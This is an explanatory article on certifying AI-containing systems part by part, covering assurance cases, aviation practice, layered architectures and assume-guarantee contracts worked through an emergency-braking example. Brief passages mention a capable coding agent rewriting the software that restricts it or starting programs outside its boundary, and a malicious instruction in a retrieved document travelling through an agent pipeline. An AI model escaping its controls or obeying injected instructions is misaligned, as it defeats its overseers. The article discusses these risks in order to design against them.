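# Certifying complex AI systems part by part, from development through deployment

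## What it means to certify an AI system part by part

Certification is a formal judgement, usually by an independent body, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Aircraft must be certified before they may carry passengers, and regulators now face the task of certifying systems that contain machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a largely French group from the aircraft, car and railway industries, uses the term more broadly, for judgements that need not involve an outside authority.

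In part-by-part, or compositional, certification, the developer divides an AI system into components, collects evidence about each, and argues from that evidence to a claim about the whole system. A certifier can instead treat the finished system as a single object, observe how it runs, and accept or reject it. Working part by part allows evidence to build up during development, and a changed component can be reassessed without reassessing the rest. The difficult step is arguing from the parts to the whole, which aviation engineers struggled with long before anyone proposed certifying a neural network.

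### A regulator's demand

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because the requirement is easy to state. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software tool for this kind of analysis, describes a hypothetical regulator that allows a car on the road only if the manufacturer shows, with confidence z, that the car keeps at least x metres from the car ahead in at least y% of cases.

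The percentage y depends on which cases are counted. A claim about ninety-nine per cent of cases on dry motorways differs from one about ninety-nine per cent of cases in a Norwegian winter. The conditions of use for which someone makes a claim (roads, weather, speeds, other traffic) form the claim's operating domain. Vin and colleagues define the domain with a program that generates driving scenes at set probabilities, so "y% of cases" means y% of the runs the program would produce.

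The requirement includes a confidence z because a bad system can pass a limited number of tests by chance. The manufacturer uses the test results to calculate a lower limit on the car's success rate. A confidence of 95% means that, if the testing and calculation were repeated many times, the calculated limit would exceed the car's true success rate at most one time in twenty. Suppose the regulator sets y at 99 and z at 95%. A car whose true success rate is below 99% passes n independent runs with a probability of less than 0.99ⁿ, which drops under 5% at n = 299. So 299 runs without a failure are enough. If the required success rate is 99.9% and the confidence stays the same, the manufacturer needs 2,995.

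An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence and assumptions to a claim about a system. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The evidence might include test runs, a mathematical proof about a piece of code, or a supplier's data sheet for a sensor. Not every regime requires an assurance case. In *Just-In-Time Certification* (2007), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, described standards-based regimes, in which the applicant follows a prescribed method and submits prescribed documents. The claims and the argument stay implicit, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence does what the standard's writers intended. Rushby thought this worked well in fields that change slowly and less well for novel designs. A learned camera system is about as novel as a safety-critical part gets, so the argument for it has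 to be explicit.

A component is a part of the system with defined inputs and outputs. In the braking system of Vin and colleagues, a perception system estimates the distance to the car ahead, a control system turns the estimate into a throttle or brake signal, and the vehicle actuator carries out the signal. The perception system has its own components: a radar, a laser sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model, and a filter that passes on the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees that the radar is accurate as long as the car ahead has a certain minimum width. The laser's maker guarantees that the laser is accurate in air free of rain and snow, but nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy.

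This arrangement gives one reason to work with parts. If the radar and the laser both read within a metre of the true distance, the median of the three readings does too, whatever the camera's reading. The manufacturer can therefore prove that the distance estimate is good in clear air behind a car of normal width, and use its test runs for rain, snow and narrow vehicles. As Vin and colleagues point out, a manufacturer that tests only the whole car cannot use the suppliers' guarantees. It therefore spends much of its budget confirming what it could have deduced.

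### Composability and compositionality

Certifying a system part by part depends on two conditions, which Rushby calls composability and compositionality. Composability means that a component keeps its own properties when engineers put it into a larger system. Compositionality means that engineers can derive the system's properties from those of its components.

A system can have composability without compositionality. For example, a simple braking system might combine a camera that estimates the distance to a stationary car to within 2 metres with a controller that commands full braking when the estimate falls to 20 metres. If both behave in the car exactly as they did on the test bench, composability holds. But when the car approaches the stationary one at 50 km/h, braking may start with only 18 metres left. On a dry road, where the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second,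 it stops in about 12 metres. On ice, where they slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, it would need 48 metres, so it hits the stationary car at roughly 40 km/h. The camera and controller behave as tested in both cases, so safety can't be derived from their properties alone.

The argument was missing a guaranteed deceleration and either a speed limit or a braking threshold that depends on speed. Vin and colleagues include the guarantee and the speed-dependent threshold. With these additions the calculation works, but only for roads on which the brakes can deliver the guaranteed deceleration. The certificate has to specify this narrower operating domain.

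The opposite failure, in which a component loses its properties when installed, is worse in one respect, because a derivation can be flawless and still start from false premises. Rushby therefore called composability a stepping stone to compositionality in the 2009 talk *Composition of Critical Properties*.

### Why the aviation regulator looks at the whole aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long experience of systems that manufacturers assemble from other companies' parts, but it did not certify those systems part by part. Rushby reported in *Compositional Certification*, another talk from 2007, that the agency certified only aircraft, engines and propellers. It had some weak mechanisms for reusable software components and for building up approval in stages, but the first certification always covered the whole system, and the agency reserved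 the right to look inside any component. Rushby knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed the compositional approach.

The reason was that components interact. Rushby wrote in 2009 that no component makes an aircraft safe, but a single one can easily make it unsafe. Whether it does depends on what surrounds it. Computer scientists already knew how to derive the joint behaviour of two programs from a written contract for each. Those methods assume that the programs affect each other only through explicit channels, such as shared variables, but components in a real machine can also affect each other in other ways.

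Two programs that exchange no data may still interfere with each other if they run on the same processor. If one takes more than its share of memory or time, the other can miss a deadline. Older aircraft were protected from this because the autopilot and the flight management system each had their own computers. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, described how newer designs run many critical functions on shared machines and therefore need partitioning, meaning operating systems and networks that stop one program from overwriting another or taking the resources it needs.

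The other way components can affect each other is through the plant, which is control engineers' term for the physical thing under control. A car's braking and steering controllers may never exchange a message and still affect each other, because both act on the same four tyres. Partitioning does not prevent this. Rushby's example from the car industry was the engine and the transmission, which companies traditionally developed separately, each with its own control system. Fitting a finished pair together could take six months. The time went on the unforeseen consequences of planned interactions, such as the transmission telling the engine to retard its ignition during a gear change, and on low-level details like the timing of messages.

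Faults can spread even through declared interfaces. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 shut down towards the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found that they were critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam. According to Rushby's account, which draws on the accident investigators' bulletin, the aircraft had two fuel-control computers that compared their condition so that the healthier one would drive the outputs to the data bus. Both had faults, and the comparison selected the one that could no longer drive the bus at all. The backup systems stayed off because, according to the computers' own signals, they had not both failed.

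In the 2011 paper, Rushby also noted that reasoning from parts to wholes succeeds most of the time, which is good enough for a laptop. Safety, however, has to hold all the time, and when it fails, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected. A rule about y% of cases is less strict than one about all cases, but an unexpected interaction undermines it just as thoroughly, because the manufacturer calculated the percentage without accounting for the interaction.

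Most of this account still holds. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the online text of the federal rules as of June 2026, still defines a "product" as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller, and it classes parts and components as "articles". The FAA can approve an article separately, for example under a technical standard, so Rushby's "only" fits product certificates better than it fits every approval the agency grants. The requirement to examine combinations has, if anything, become firmer. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, requires applicants to evaluate systems and their components both separately and in relation to other systems. The agency explained that modern aircraft systems are much more integrated than they were in 1970, when it set the earlier criteria, and that the rules for different systems could leave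 a hazard that none of them covered.

Congress pushed the same way after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. In its certification reform law (U.S. Congress, 2020), it directed the FAA to ensure that evaluations of proposed changes consider the integrated aircraft, including effects on existing systems. That reform has moved slowly. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) still consists of recommendations.

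Shared resources have also become a harder problem than they were in 2007, because processors now have several cores. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) warns applicants that programs on different cores can interfere even when no data or control passes between them, and that a program may take significantly longer when the other cores are busy. The guidance also favours tests on the actual chip in its final configuration over simulations of its internal mechanisms. A car maker that runs its camera model and its braking controller on one such chip cannot fully establish the controller's timing until it knows what else will run alongside it.

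Even so, there are practical reasons to certify systems part by part, and they existed before machine learning arrived. By 2009 Rushby was calling whole-system certification "ruinously expensive, even infeasible". Manufacturers rely heavily on subcontractors and see little of the designs inside the subsystems they buy. Component suppliers want approval they can carry from one customer to the next.

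### What learned components add

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. The camera model is the learned component in the braking system, and it makes whole-system certification and certification by parts harder in different ways.

The first problem is that nobody can completely specify what the camera's learned component must do. An engineer can state what a braking controller must do for every combination of distance and speed, and check the code against that statement, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a car 20 metres away. Developers use training examples instead, and Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" among the seven main challenges for certifying machine-learning systems. It is easy to state a guarantee for the camera's output, such as an error of at most 2 metres, but hard to state when that guarantee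 holds. Certifying the system part by part requires conditions that someone can check, such as a minimum width for the radar or clear air for the laser, and the camera has no comparable condition.

Delseny and colleagues also note that data essentially determine what a learned algorithm does, whereas a classical algorithm's behaviour essentially depends on its instructions. An inspector can read the camera model's code to learn how it computes, but will learn very little about whether it recognises a lorry with a mirrored back door. Aviation's long-standing right to look inside a component is therefore less useful when the inside consists of millions of numbers. The training set is only a sample of the situations the camera will meet, so the evidence has to cover where the sample came from and what it lacks.

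Developers retrain their models on new data, sometimes often. Vin and colleagues note that even a small update can invalidate all the earlier analysis of a system tested as a whole. If the car gets a new camera model, its 299 clean runs no longer count and testing starts again from zero, even though the controller and brakes are unchanged. The strongest practical argument for working by parts is that a compositional analysis requires new tests or a new proof only for the changed component. The proof about the controller still holds.

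How much work part-by-part certification saves after an update depends on how cleanly the evidence for each part can be separated. A proof that the controller brakes at a given estimated distance holds whichever camera supplied the estimate. But road tests of the controller with the old camera may not apply to a new one, which may err in different places and for longer stretches even if its average error is lower. Someone therefore has to work out which evidence still applies after the update.

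The work runs in roughly this order. The developer divides the system into parts, gives each a responsibility, and writes down what each part assumes and promises. The developer then gathers evidence for each part and calculates what the parts support when all of them must hold together. Monitors and fallbacks cover some of the conditions in which an assumption fails. The developer also searches separately for dangerous combinations of parts that each meet their own requirements. An assessor judges the finished case, and every later change reopens some of it. Dividing the system is less routine than it looks because an assurance case may not divide along the same lines as the system's architecture, an observation Rushby credits to Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly.

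## Dividing the system into layers with separate responsibilities

Before developers can divide a system, they have to decide what belongs to it, which safety engineers call drawing the system boundary. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), designers usually put the parts of the world they control inside the boundary and treat everything else as environment. If they draw the boundary too small, they leave out things they are responsible for, and nobody addresses the risks. Drawing it too big makes them answer for risks they cannot control.

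The emergency braking system includes the sensors, the filter, the controller and the brakes, while the road, the weather and the other cars are outside it. The tyres are harder to place because the manufacturer chooses the first set, but the car's owner wears them down and buys the replacements. If the manufacturer includes the tyres in the system, it is responsible even when drivers never replace them. If it leaves them outside, it has to assume a level of grip, and the certificate covers only cars whose tyres have, say, at least three millimetres of tread. Either choice can work as long as the analysis accounts for the tyres.

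In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend setting requirements first for the whole service, including any roadside sensors and cloud systems, and then assigning them to vehicles and components. This makes sense for a company that runs driverless taxis and controls most of the service. But for a car maker whose brakes depend on neither roadside sensors nor the cloud, it would mainly bring in risks the company can do nothing about.

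### Boundaries around highly capable AI

Long claims more broadly that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises hard scientific problems, and that these are the same problems studied in agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it reasons and acts. Drawing the boundary is the first step of the method, so it is a good place to test the claim.

One difficulty is deciding what to draw the boundary around. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, points out that "an AI" can mean the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), one running instance with its tools, or a persona that many models share. This matters for certification because evidence about the weights gives a regulator little information about an instance with access to a company's email.

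Developers can choose where to draw the system's boundary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) focuses on the training run. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and Walpole, 2026) applies three system-safety methods to an AI coding agent that its developer deploys internally. Neither choice requires a theory of agency, because a developer can list the weights, servers, tools, permissions and staff it controls and draw the boundary around them.

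Keeping components on their side of the boundary is harder. A braking system cannot change its own tyres, but a coding agent with wide permissions might rewrite the software that restricts it or start a program on a machine that nobody listed. Agent foundations has a similar standard topic. The essay *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* explains that the classical theory of rational agents has problems when an agent is part of the environment it reasons about.

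Ordinary access controls can enforce the boundary against an agent of limited ability. With a more capable agent, the developer needs evidence that the agent can't get around the controls, which is part of what the safety case was supposed to establish. Long's claim therefore looks strong for agents that can act on their own surroundings but weak for a braking system. OpenAI concedes part of the claim. It treats safety cases as something to work towards, and expects to struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

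### Three schemes of layers

Developers often begin by dividing the system inside the boundary into layers. A layer is a group of functions that share one responsibility, and it need not be a single piece of software.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides a system into three layers by the kind of decision each makes. The reactions layer handles low-level feedback, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles unexpected situations, including those in which the system should break a rule, for example by driving on the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. Some systems need only two of the layers. A robot vacuum cleaner can respond to almost any trouble by switching itself off, and an automated share-trading program works too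 fast for reasoning about principles. A train without staff on board needs all three layers.

The system is divided this way because different layers suit different methods of verification. In model checking, a program explores every possible execution of a model of the system and looks for one that violates a requirement. This works well for the rules layer, and engineers have used it on communication protocols, air traffic control and wheel brakes. It works less well for the reactions layer, where speeds and forces change continuously, so the checker must either handle differential equations or use a coarse approximation. For that layer, engineers have also used theorem proving, in which a person constructs a proof and a computer checks it, for instance to show that a control system is stable. Testing is common for both the rules and reactions layers. For the principles layer, researchers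 have model-checked the code of some decision-making programs, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing that layer.

This scheme makes it easier to prove why a system acts as it does. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding up is the best way to avoid a crash. If a separate program with explicit goals makes the decision, a model checker can show that it never chooses to exceed the stored limit except to avoid a crash. The proof does not check whether the program's information is correct. Sensor readings must be turned into facts such as "obstacle ahead" between the reactions layer and the rules layer, which is where a learned camera model works. Recognising that a situation is exceptional similarly happens between the rules and principles layers.

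*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use learned models to act, divides these systems into four layers. The model layer proposes actions and estimates how uncertain they are. The system layer, which includes the controllers, motors and hardware safeguards, limits the proposed actions and carries them out. The evidence layer establishes which claims the tests and proofs justify, and the deployment layer keeps those claims valid during use through monitoring, human intervention and control of updates.

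The evidence and deployment layers are activities rather than parts of the machine, although the deployment layer relies on some monitoring software inside it. They are worth including because if an operator fits a robot arm with a heavier tool, the arm's braking distance changes and the old evidence may no longer apply, even though every part works. But readers could mistake the four layers in a diagram for four barriers between a bad decision and an injury, when test reports can't stop a robot arm.

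Separating the model layer from the system layer makes physical limits easier to prove. If a local controller caps the arm's force and the model can't override it, an engineer can prove, without knowing anything about the model, that the arm never exceeds the cap. But a push within the cap can still be unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that one command can have different consequences in different states. A push that is harmless against a box could injure someone on a ladder. A correct command can also become dangerous by arriving late, so the survey recommends setting a maximum age for data and a lifetime for each command, and restricting the machine when either limit is exceeded.

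*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) covers vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its "assurance stack" combines the activities of system construction, testing and verification with a runtime layer in which a simpler, verified controller can take over from the learned one. The stack is a research agenda and not yet a method with a record of results.

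The most useful division is between perception and a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects in a scene, their positions and their relationships. Safety requirements concern objects and distances, not pixels, so engineers can state and check them from the world model onward. This works only if perception passes enough information to the world model. A perception component that reports a pedestrian should also report where and when it detected one, how uncertain the detection is, what evidence supports it, and in which conditions such reports are reliable. It also needs a way to report "unknown".

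Whether the description matches the street remains an open question. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the world model, and they don't want other components to treat that model as the truth. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the planner can satisfy every requirement about the objects on its list and still hit someone. None of these schemes solves that problem, but they do separate it from the proofs about the controller.

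### Splitting a claim by component or by property

The assurance case needs its own division into parts. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs as a tree, dividing the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Each split can be by architecture, with one claim for each component, or by attribute, with one claim for each property, such as timing or reliability.

Timing shows how splitting by attribute first differs from splitting by architecture first. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second. Suppose the camera takes 100 milliseconds to produce a distance, the filter and the controller together take 50, and the brakes need 200 to build up pressure. The total is 350 milliseconds, in which the car travels almost 5 metres. Splitting by attribute first gives one claim that covers the entire delay. With an architecture-first split, each supplier can show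 that its own component is fast enough and still miss the time that readings spend waiting between components. A controller that reads its inputs every 50 milliseconds can add up to 50 milliseconds of waiting, or another 0.7 metres, which no component's data sheet includes.

Splitting by attribute has drawbacks too. No single supplier is responsible for timing as a whole, and a new camera model may affect every branch of the tree. Some attributes also make little sense for a single component. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of safety, which is a property of the whole system. They split by architecture first, then by attribute within each component. They add that the developer must also show some things about components that don't follow from the top claim, such as that the supply chain is trustworthy and that the component will keep meeting its requirements.

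Whichever split comes first, the author has to justify why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one. Bloomfield and colleagues call this justification a side claim. They often omit it from outlines for brevity, but a real case has to spell it out. For a system whose parts will change, splitting by architecture first is usually better because a new part then affects fewer branches. Total delay and anything else that adds up along the chain still need their own claims at the level of the whole car.

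### What makes a good cut

A boundary between two components is useful for certification if the interface is narrow, someone can check a claim there, one party is responsible for each component, and something prevents the components from affecting each other by any other route.

When an interface is wide, each side depends on many details of the other. Rushby's *Beyond Integration* links excessively complex mutual assumptions to the tight coupling and complex interactions that the sociologist Charles Perrow identified as a source of accidents. A checkable claim gives the assessor something to measure. For example, an engineer can compare a reported distance with the true one. When companies share responsibility, each may expect the other to have done the testing. And if another program can overwrite a controller's memory, a proof about the controller's code gives little assurance.

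Preventing interference requires special machinery, which Rushby calls an integration framework. It guarantees certain properties of the whole system without the components' cooperation, even if some are faulty or malicious. One example is a separation kernel, a small core of an operating system that divides a computer into compartments. Each compartment has its own memory and share of processor time, and programs in different compartments can communicate only through channels the designer has allowed. The kernel is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, and every other argument about separation on that computer relies on it. Chips with several processor cores make separation harder, for the reasons in the FAA's guidance.

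A time-triggered bus does the same job for the network between computers. On many ordinary networks, a device sends a message as soon as it has one ready, so a busy or faulty device can delay the others. On a time-triggered bus, the designers fix a timetable in advance. The devices keep their clocks synchronised, each one sends only in its own slots, and a guardian circuit can block a device that transmits at the wrong time. A controller therefore receives its messages at the same times in the finished car as it did on the test bench, even if the engineers have connected other devices.

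Rushby gives two anecdotes in which a time-triggered architecture cut integration work from months to a few hours. One involved fitting a car engine to a gearbox. The other involved getting a second channel of an aircraft engine controller to cooperate with one that already worked.

Rushby's talk gives no further details of either project, so the figures are only a rough indication. They also measure integration labour, not safety. An engine and a gearbox on a perfectly timed network still act on the same shaft, and the network cannot prevent a badly chosen gear change. If the figures are typical, though, most of those months went on the timing and exchange of messages, which a developer can settle once for all components. Rushby concluded cautiously that assurance by parts "may not be fully achievable", but that developers could use far more of the techniques that support it.

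### The cuts in the braking system

The table applies the four tests to the interfaces between successive parts of the braking system, assuming the car maker writes the filter and controller itself.

| Cut | What crosses it | Claim to check there | Who is responsible | What keeps the parts separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar or laser to filter | A distance | Error against the true distance | The sensor's maker | Separate hardware |
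| Camera to filter | A distance | Error against the true distance, but no checkable condition for when it stays small | The car maker, since nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy | A separation kernel, if the camera model shares a computer |
| Filter to controller | One distance | The output is the median of the inputs | The car maker | A separation kernel |
| Controller to brakes | A brake command | The command is right for the given distance and speed | The car maker | A time-triggered bus |
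| Brakes to road | Force through the tyres | Deceleration on a specified surface | The brake supplier, the tyre maker and the car's owner | Nothing: steering uses the same tyres |

The cuts around the filter and the controller are the best because few numbers cross them, an engineer can prove the claims, and the car maker is responsible for both parts. The cut between the brakes and the road is the worst, but the developer can't avoid it because that is where the system has its effect. The developer therefore has to state the assumptions about tyres and road surface explicitly.

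The three sensor interfaces are narrow, because each passes on only a distance, but they separate the parts less well than they appear to. A distance alone leaves out where it was measured from, to which object, and when. If the radar is in the front bumper and the camera is behind the windscreen, two metres further back, and each measures from its own position, their readings will differ by two metres even when both are perfectly accurate. On a bend, the radar may pick up a car in the next lane while the camera tracks the one ahead, and the median then mixes distances to two different cars. Readings can also come from different moments. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a reading a tenth of a second old is wrong by 1.4 metres.

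Each sensor should report the distance from an agreed point on the car to an identified vehicle, along with the time of the measurement. Zheng and colleagues similarly include coordinate systems, units and time in the definition of an interface. The next step is to turn these requirements into a contract for each part.

### When one network does everything

Some developers replace most of this chain with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. This removes the filter and the controller, and with them the best places to divide the system. Inside the network, each stage passes the next thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, so the interface between them is wide and carries no claim that can be checked.

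Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision algorithms may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, but they think engineers could in principle state suitable properties for other learned components, such as planners. A developer who keeps vision and planning separate can therefore still hope to verify the planner, but a single network that does both has no separate planner to verify.

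If the network is trained to output the distance to the car ahead as well as the brake command, an engineer can check the distance, but nothing guarantees that the command depends on it. The two outputs may rely on different features of the image, so the network might correctly output 20 metres and still fail to brake. Adding the distance output solves the problem only if a separate controller computes the command from it, which restores the separation between perception and control.

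Developers can still make some divisions around the network. Bloomfield and colleagues separate the algorithm from the platform that runs it, which works for any network. One set of evidence can show that the computer performs the network's calculations correctly and on time, and another can address whether the results are good. The developer can also put a limiter between the network and the actuators, as in the separation between the model and system layers. A limiter can stop a car from accelerating or steering too sharply, but it is less helpful for emergency braking, where the dangerous failure is failing to send a command. Protecting against that failure requires a second channel with its own sensor, such as a radar that can trigger the brakes itself, and the developer then relies on a monitor and a fallback.

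Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when one large model reads the documents, makes the plan and carries it out. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* proposes dividing the job among components such as a planner, a retriever and a supervised executor, each with limited information, computing power, authority or means of action. Many harms require more than one of these resources. To leak a private file, for example, an agent must be able to both read it and send it somewhere.

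How well this division works depends on what the components pass to each other. Free text can carry almost any instruction, so if the components exchange it, a malicious instruction in a retrieved document can travel through the planner to the executor. Limits on what each component is permitted to do are easier to check. If the operating system gives the executor no network access, the executor can't send a file to an outside server, whatever text it receives.

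## Writing down what each part assumes and promises

A contract for a component is a pair of statements, (A, G). The assumption A describes the inputs and surroundings the component needs, and the guarantee G describes what the component does when A holds. The idea grew out of Tony Hoare's logic for programs, which pairs a condition that holds before a program runs with one that holds after it finishes. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (Filippidis and Murray, 2015) describes how computer scientists extended this approach to programs that never finish, such as the controller of a nuclear reactor, and later to machines with physical parts.

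Engineers check a contract against traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of one run, covering the component's inputs and outputs and the state of the road. A trace satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G ("A implies G") is true, which is always the case unless the assumption A is true and the guarantee G is false. In the braking system of Vin and colleagues, the radar's assumption is that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and its guarantee is a reading within 0.1 metres of the true distance. If the radar is 5 metres off behind a motorcycle, it still satisfies its contract, because the motorcycle is narrower than 1.8 metres.

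A contract can therefore hold and still be worthless. If the radar's maker assumed that the car ahead was 10 metres wide, a box that produced random numbers would satisfy the contract, because no car is that wide. An assessor has to check how often the assumption is true in the operating domain, as well as whether the promise holds whenever the assumption is true.

### Replacing and combining parts

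Suppose a car maker writes a contract C₂ for the radar it needs, and a supplier offers one with contract C₁. C₁ refines C₂ if any part that satisfies C₁ will also do where the car maker needs C₂. This takes two conditions:

A₂ ⇒ A₁

(A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

The first means that the supplier's radar works in all the conditions the car maker cares about. The second means that any radar keeping the supplier's promise also keeps the one the car maker needs. If the car maker needs readings within 0.5 metres behind cars at least 1.8 metres wide, a radar accurate to 0.1 metres behind cars at least 1.6 metres wide will do. A radar with the same accuracy that needs a width of 2 metres won't, because its promise doesn't cover cars between 1.8 and 2 metres wide.

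Composition turns the contracts of two connected parts into one contract for the pair. It starts by replacing each guarantee Gᵢ with Aᵢ ⇒ Gᵢ. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) calls this step saturation, and it changes neither which components satisfy a contract nor which surroundings suit it. With the new guarantees, the contract for the pair is:

G = G₁ ∧ G₂

A = (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬G

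The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The guarantee is that both parts keep their contracts. The "¬G" in the assumption allows one part to supply what the other needs. Suppose perception assumes clear air and guarantees an accurate distance, while the controller assumes an accurate distance. Without "¬G", the pair would assume both clear air and an accurate distance, even though the distance is internal to the pair. In any run in clear air, if both parts keep their contracts, the distance is accurate, so A₁ ∧ A₂ is true. If either part breaks its contract, ¬G is true. The combined assumption holds in both cases, so the car maker only has to ensure clear air.

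Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, derive the formula from the requirement that each part, together with any permitted surroundings, must satisfy the other part's assumptions. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states it for any finite number of contracts.

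Engineers can also work backwards from a contract for the whole system and one for the part they already have, using an operation called the quotient to calculate the contract for the missing part. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) applies the quotient to an emergency-braking design. The vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second and must stay at least 1 metre short of an obstacle over the next second. The software calculated that the missing controller may command at most d − 1.5 metres per second when the obstacle is d metres away. A car maker could include a limit like this in an order to a supplier.

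### From the contracts to a safe distance

The table simplifies the contracts that Vin and colleagues wrote for their braking system. Time runs in steps, and speeds are in metres per step. The true distance to the car ahead is d, the distance reading the controller receives is r, the car's speed is v, and b means full braking. A prime marks a value one step later, so v′ is the next speed. B(v) is the distance at which the controller must brake when the speed is v.

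| Part | Assumption | Guarantee in words | Guarantee in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | No rain or snow, and a car ahead at least 1.8 m wide | The reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance | d − 0.1 ≤ r ≤ d + 0.1 |
| Controller | None | It brakes fully if the reading is at or below the threshold plus 0.1 m | r ≤ B(v) + 0.1 ⇒ b |
| Brakes | None | Full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 in one step, or brings it to zero | b ⇒ (v′ = v − 0.9 or v′ = 0) |

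The requirement for the whole car is that d always stays above 5 metres. Proving this also requires assuming that the speedometer is exact and that the car starts at rest, further from the car ahead than the threshold. Two more assumptions are that neither car reverses or exceeds a speed of 5.4, and that the car gains at most 0.5 in speed per step. The last assumption is that the distance changes only through the two cars' speeds, so d′ = d − (v − w), where w is the speed of the car ahead.

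If the true distance is at most B(v), the reading is at most B(v) + 0.1, so the controller brakes fully and the speed drops by 0.9 or to zero. The extra 0.1 in the controller's contract allows for the perception error. Without it, a reading slightly too high could delay the braking.

We still need to choose the threshold. Let S(v) be the distance the car covers while braking from speed v to a stop, which is the sum v + (v − 0.9) + (v − 1.8) and so on, for as long as the terms are positive. From the top speed of 5.4, the sum is 18.9 metres. The car is safe if it has more than S(v) + 5 metres in front of it at every step.

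When the car brakes fully, it travels at most v metres in the next step and its stopping distance shrinks by at least v metres, so the 5-metre margin is preserved. When it doesn't brake fully, the true distance must be above B(v). In the next step the car may travel v metres and gain 0.5 in speed, so B(v) must be at least 5 + v + S(v + 0.5), with the speed capped at 5.4. This gives 5 + 5.4 + 18.9 = 29.3 metres at top speed and 5.5 metres at rest, so the car starts with enough room. Since it also keeps enough room at each later step, the distance never falls to 5 metres.

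Together, the three contracts and the further assumptions therefore refine the regulator's requirement, with x equal to 5 metres. This result holds only where the perception contract's assumption holds.

### When two parts depend on each other

The braking proof runs in one direction, from perception to the brakes, but two components often depend on each other. A camera model might read distances accurately only below a certain speed, while the controller can keep the car below that speed only if the distances are accurate. Computer scientists have a rule for such cases. As Rushby states it, if one program guarantees P provided that Q holds, and another guarantees Q provided that P holds, the two together guarantee P and Q.

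The rule is invalid if the contracts are plain implications. When P and Q are both false, "Q implies P" and "P implies Q" are both true, so each program satisfies its contract. The composition formula therefore guarantees only that P and Q are either both true or both false.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use a stronger contract to let two components safely rely on each other's guarantees. Each component must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its environment satisfies its assumption. They had earlier used plain implication, which let a component break its guarantee first as long as its environment broke the assumption later. Under the stronger contract, the circular argument works by induction over time. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if both have held up to some step, each component must keep its guarantee for one more step, so both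 guarantees always hold.

The argument works only if a failure happens at a definite moment. This is the case for what computer scientists call safety properties, which claim that nothing bad ever happens (for example, "the car never exceeds the speed limit"), but not for liveness properties, which claim that something good eventually happens.

Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other is 0, and it is correct to conclude that both stay at 0. Each program also guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 if the other eventually is, but it is wrong to conclude that both will eventually be 1, because both stay at 0 forever.

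If 1 is a request to brake, the programs correspond to a camera channel and a radar channel that each wait for the other's confirmation. The car drives into the obstacle, but neither channel has violated its contract, because at every moment, it could still brake later.

A deadline, which emergency braking needs anyway, removes the loophole. Suppose each channel must request braking by step 10, provided the other does. At step 9 neither has missed the deadline, so under the stronger contract each must request braking by step 10 without waiting to see whether the other will. The copying programs don't do this, and an engineer who tests either one alone will find the fault.

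Some systems have no natural deadline. McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), considered a processor in which an instruction may have to wait for another's result. He proved that each instruction finishes, assuming only that those that entered the processor earlier finish, so the chain of waiting has a beginning. Filippidis and Murray try to prevent the problem at the design stage, with an algorithm that writes contracts whose "eventually" promises don't depend on each other in a circle.

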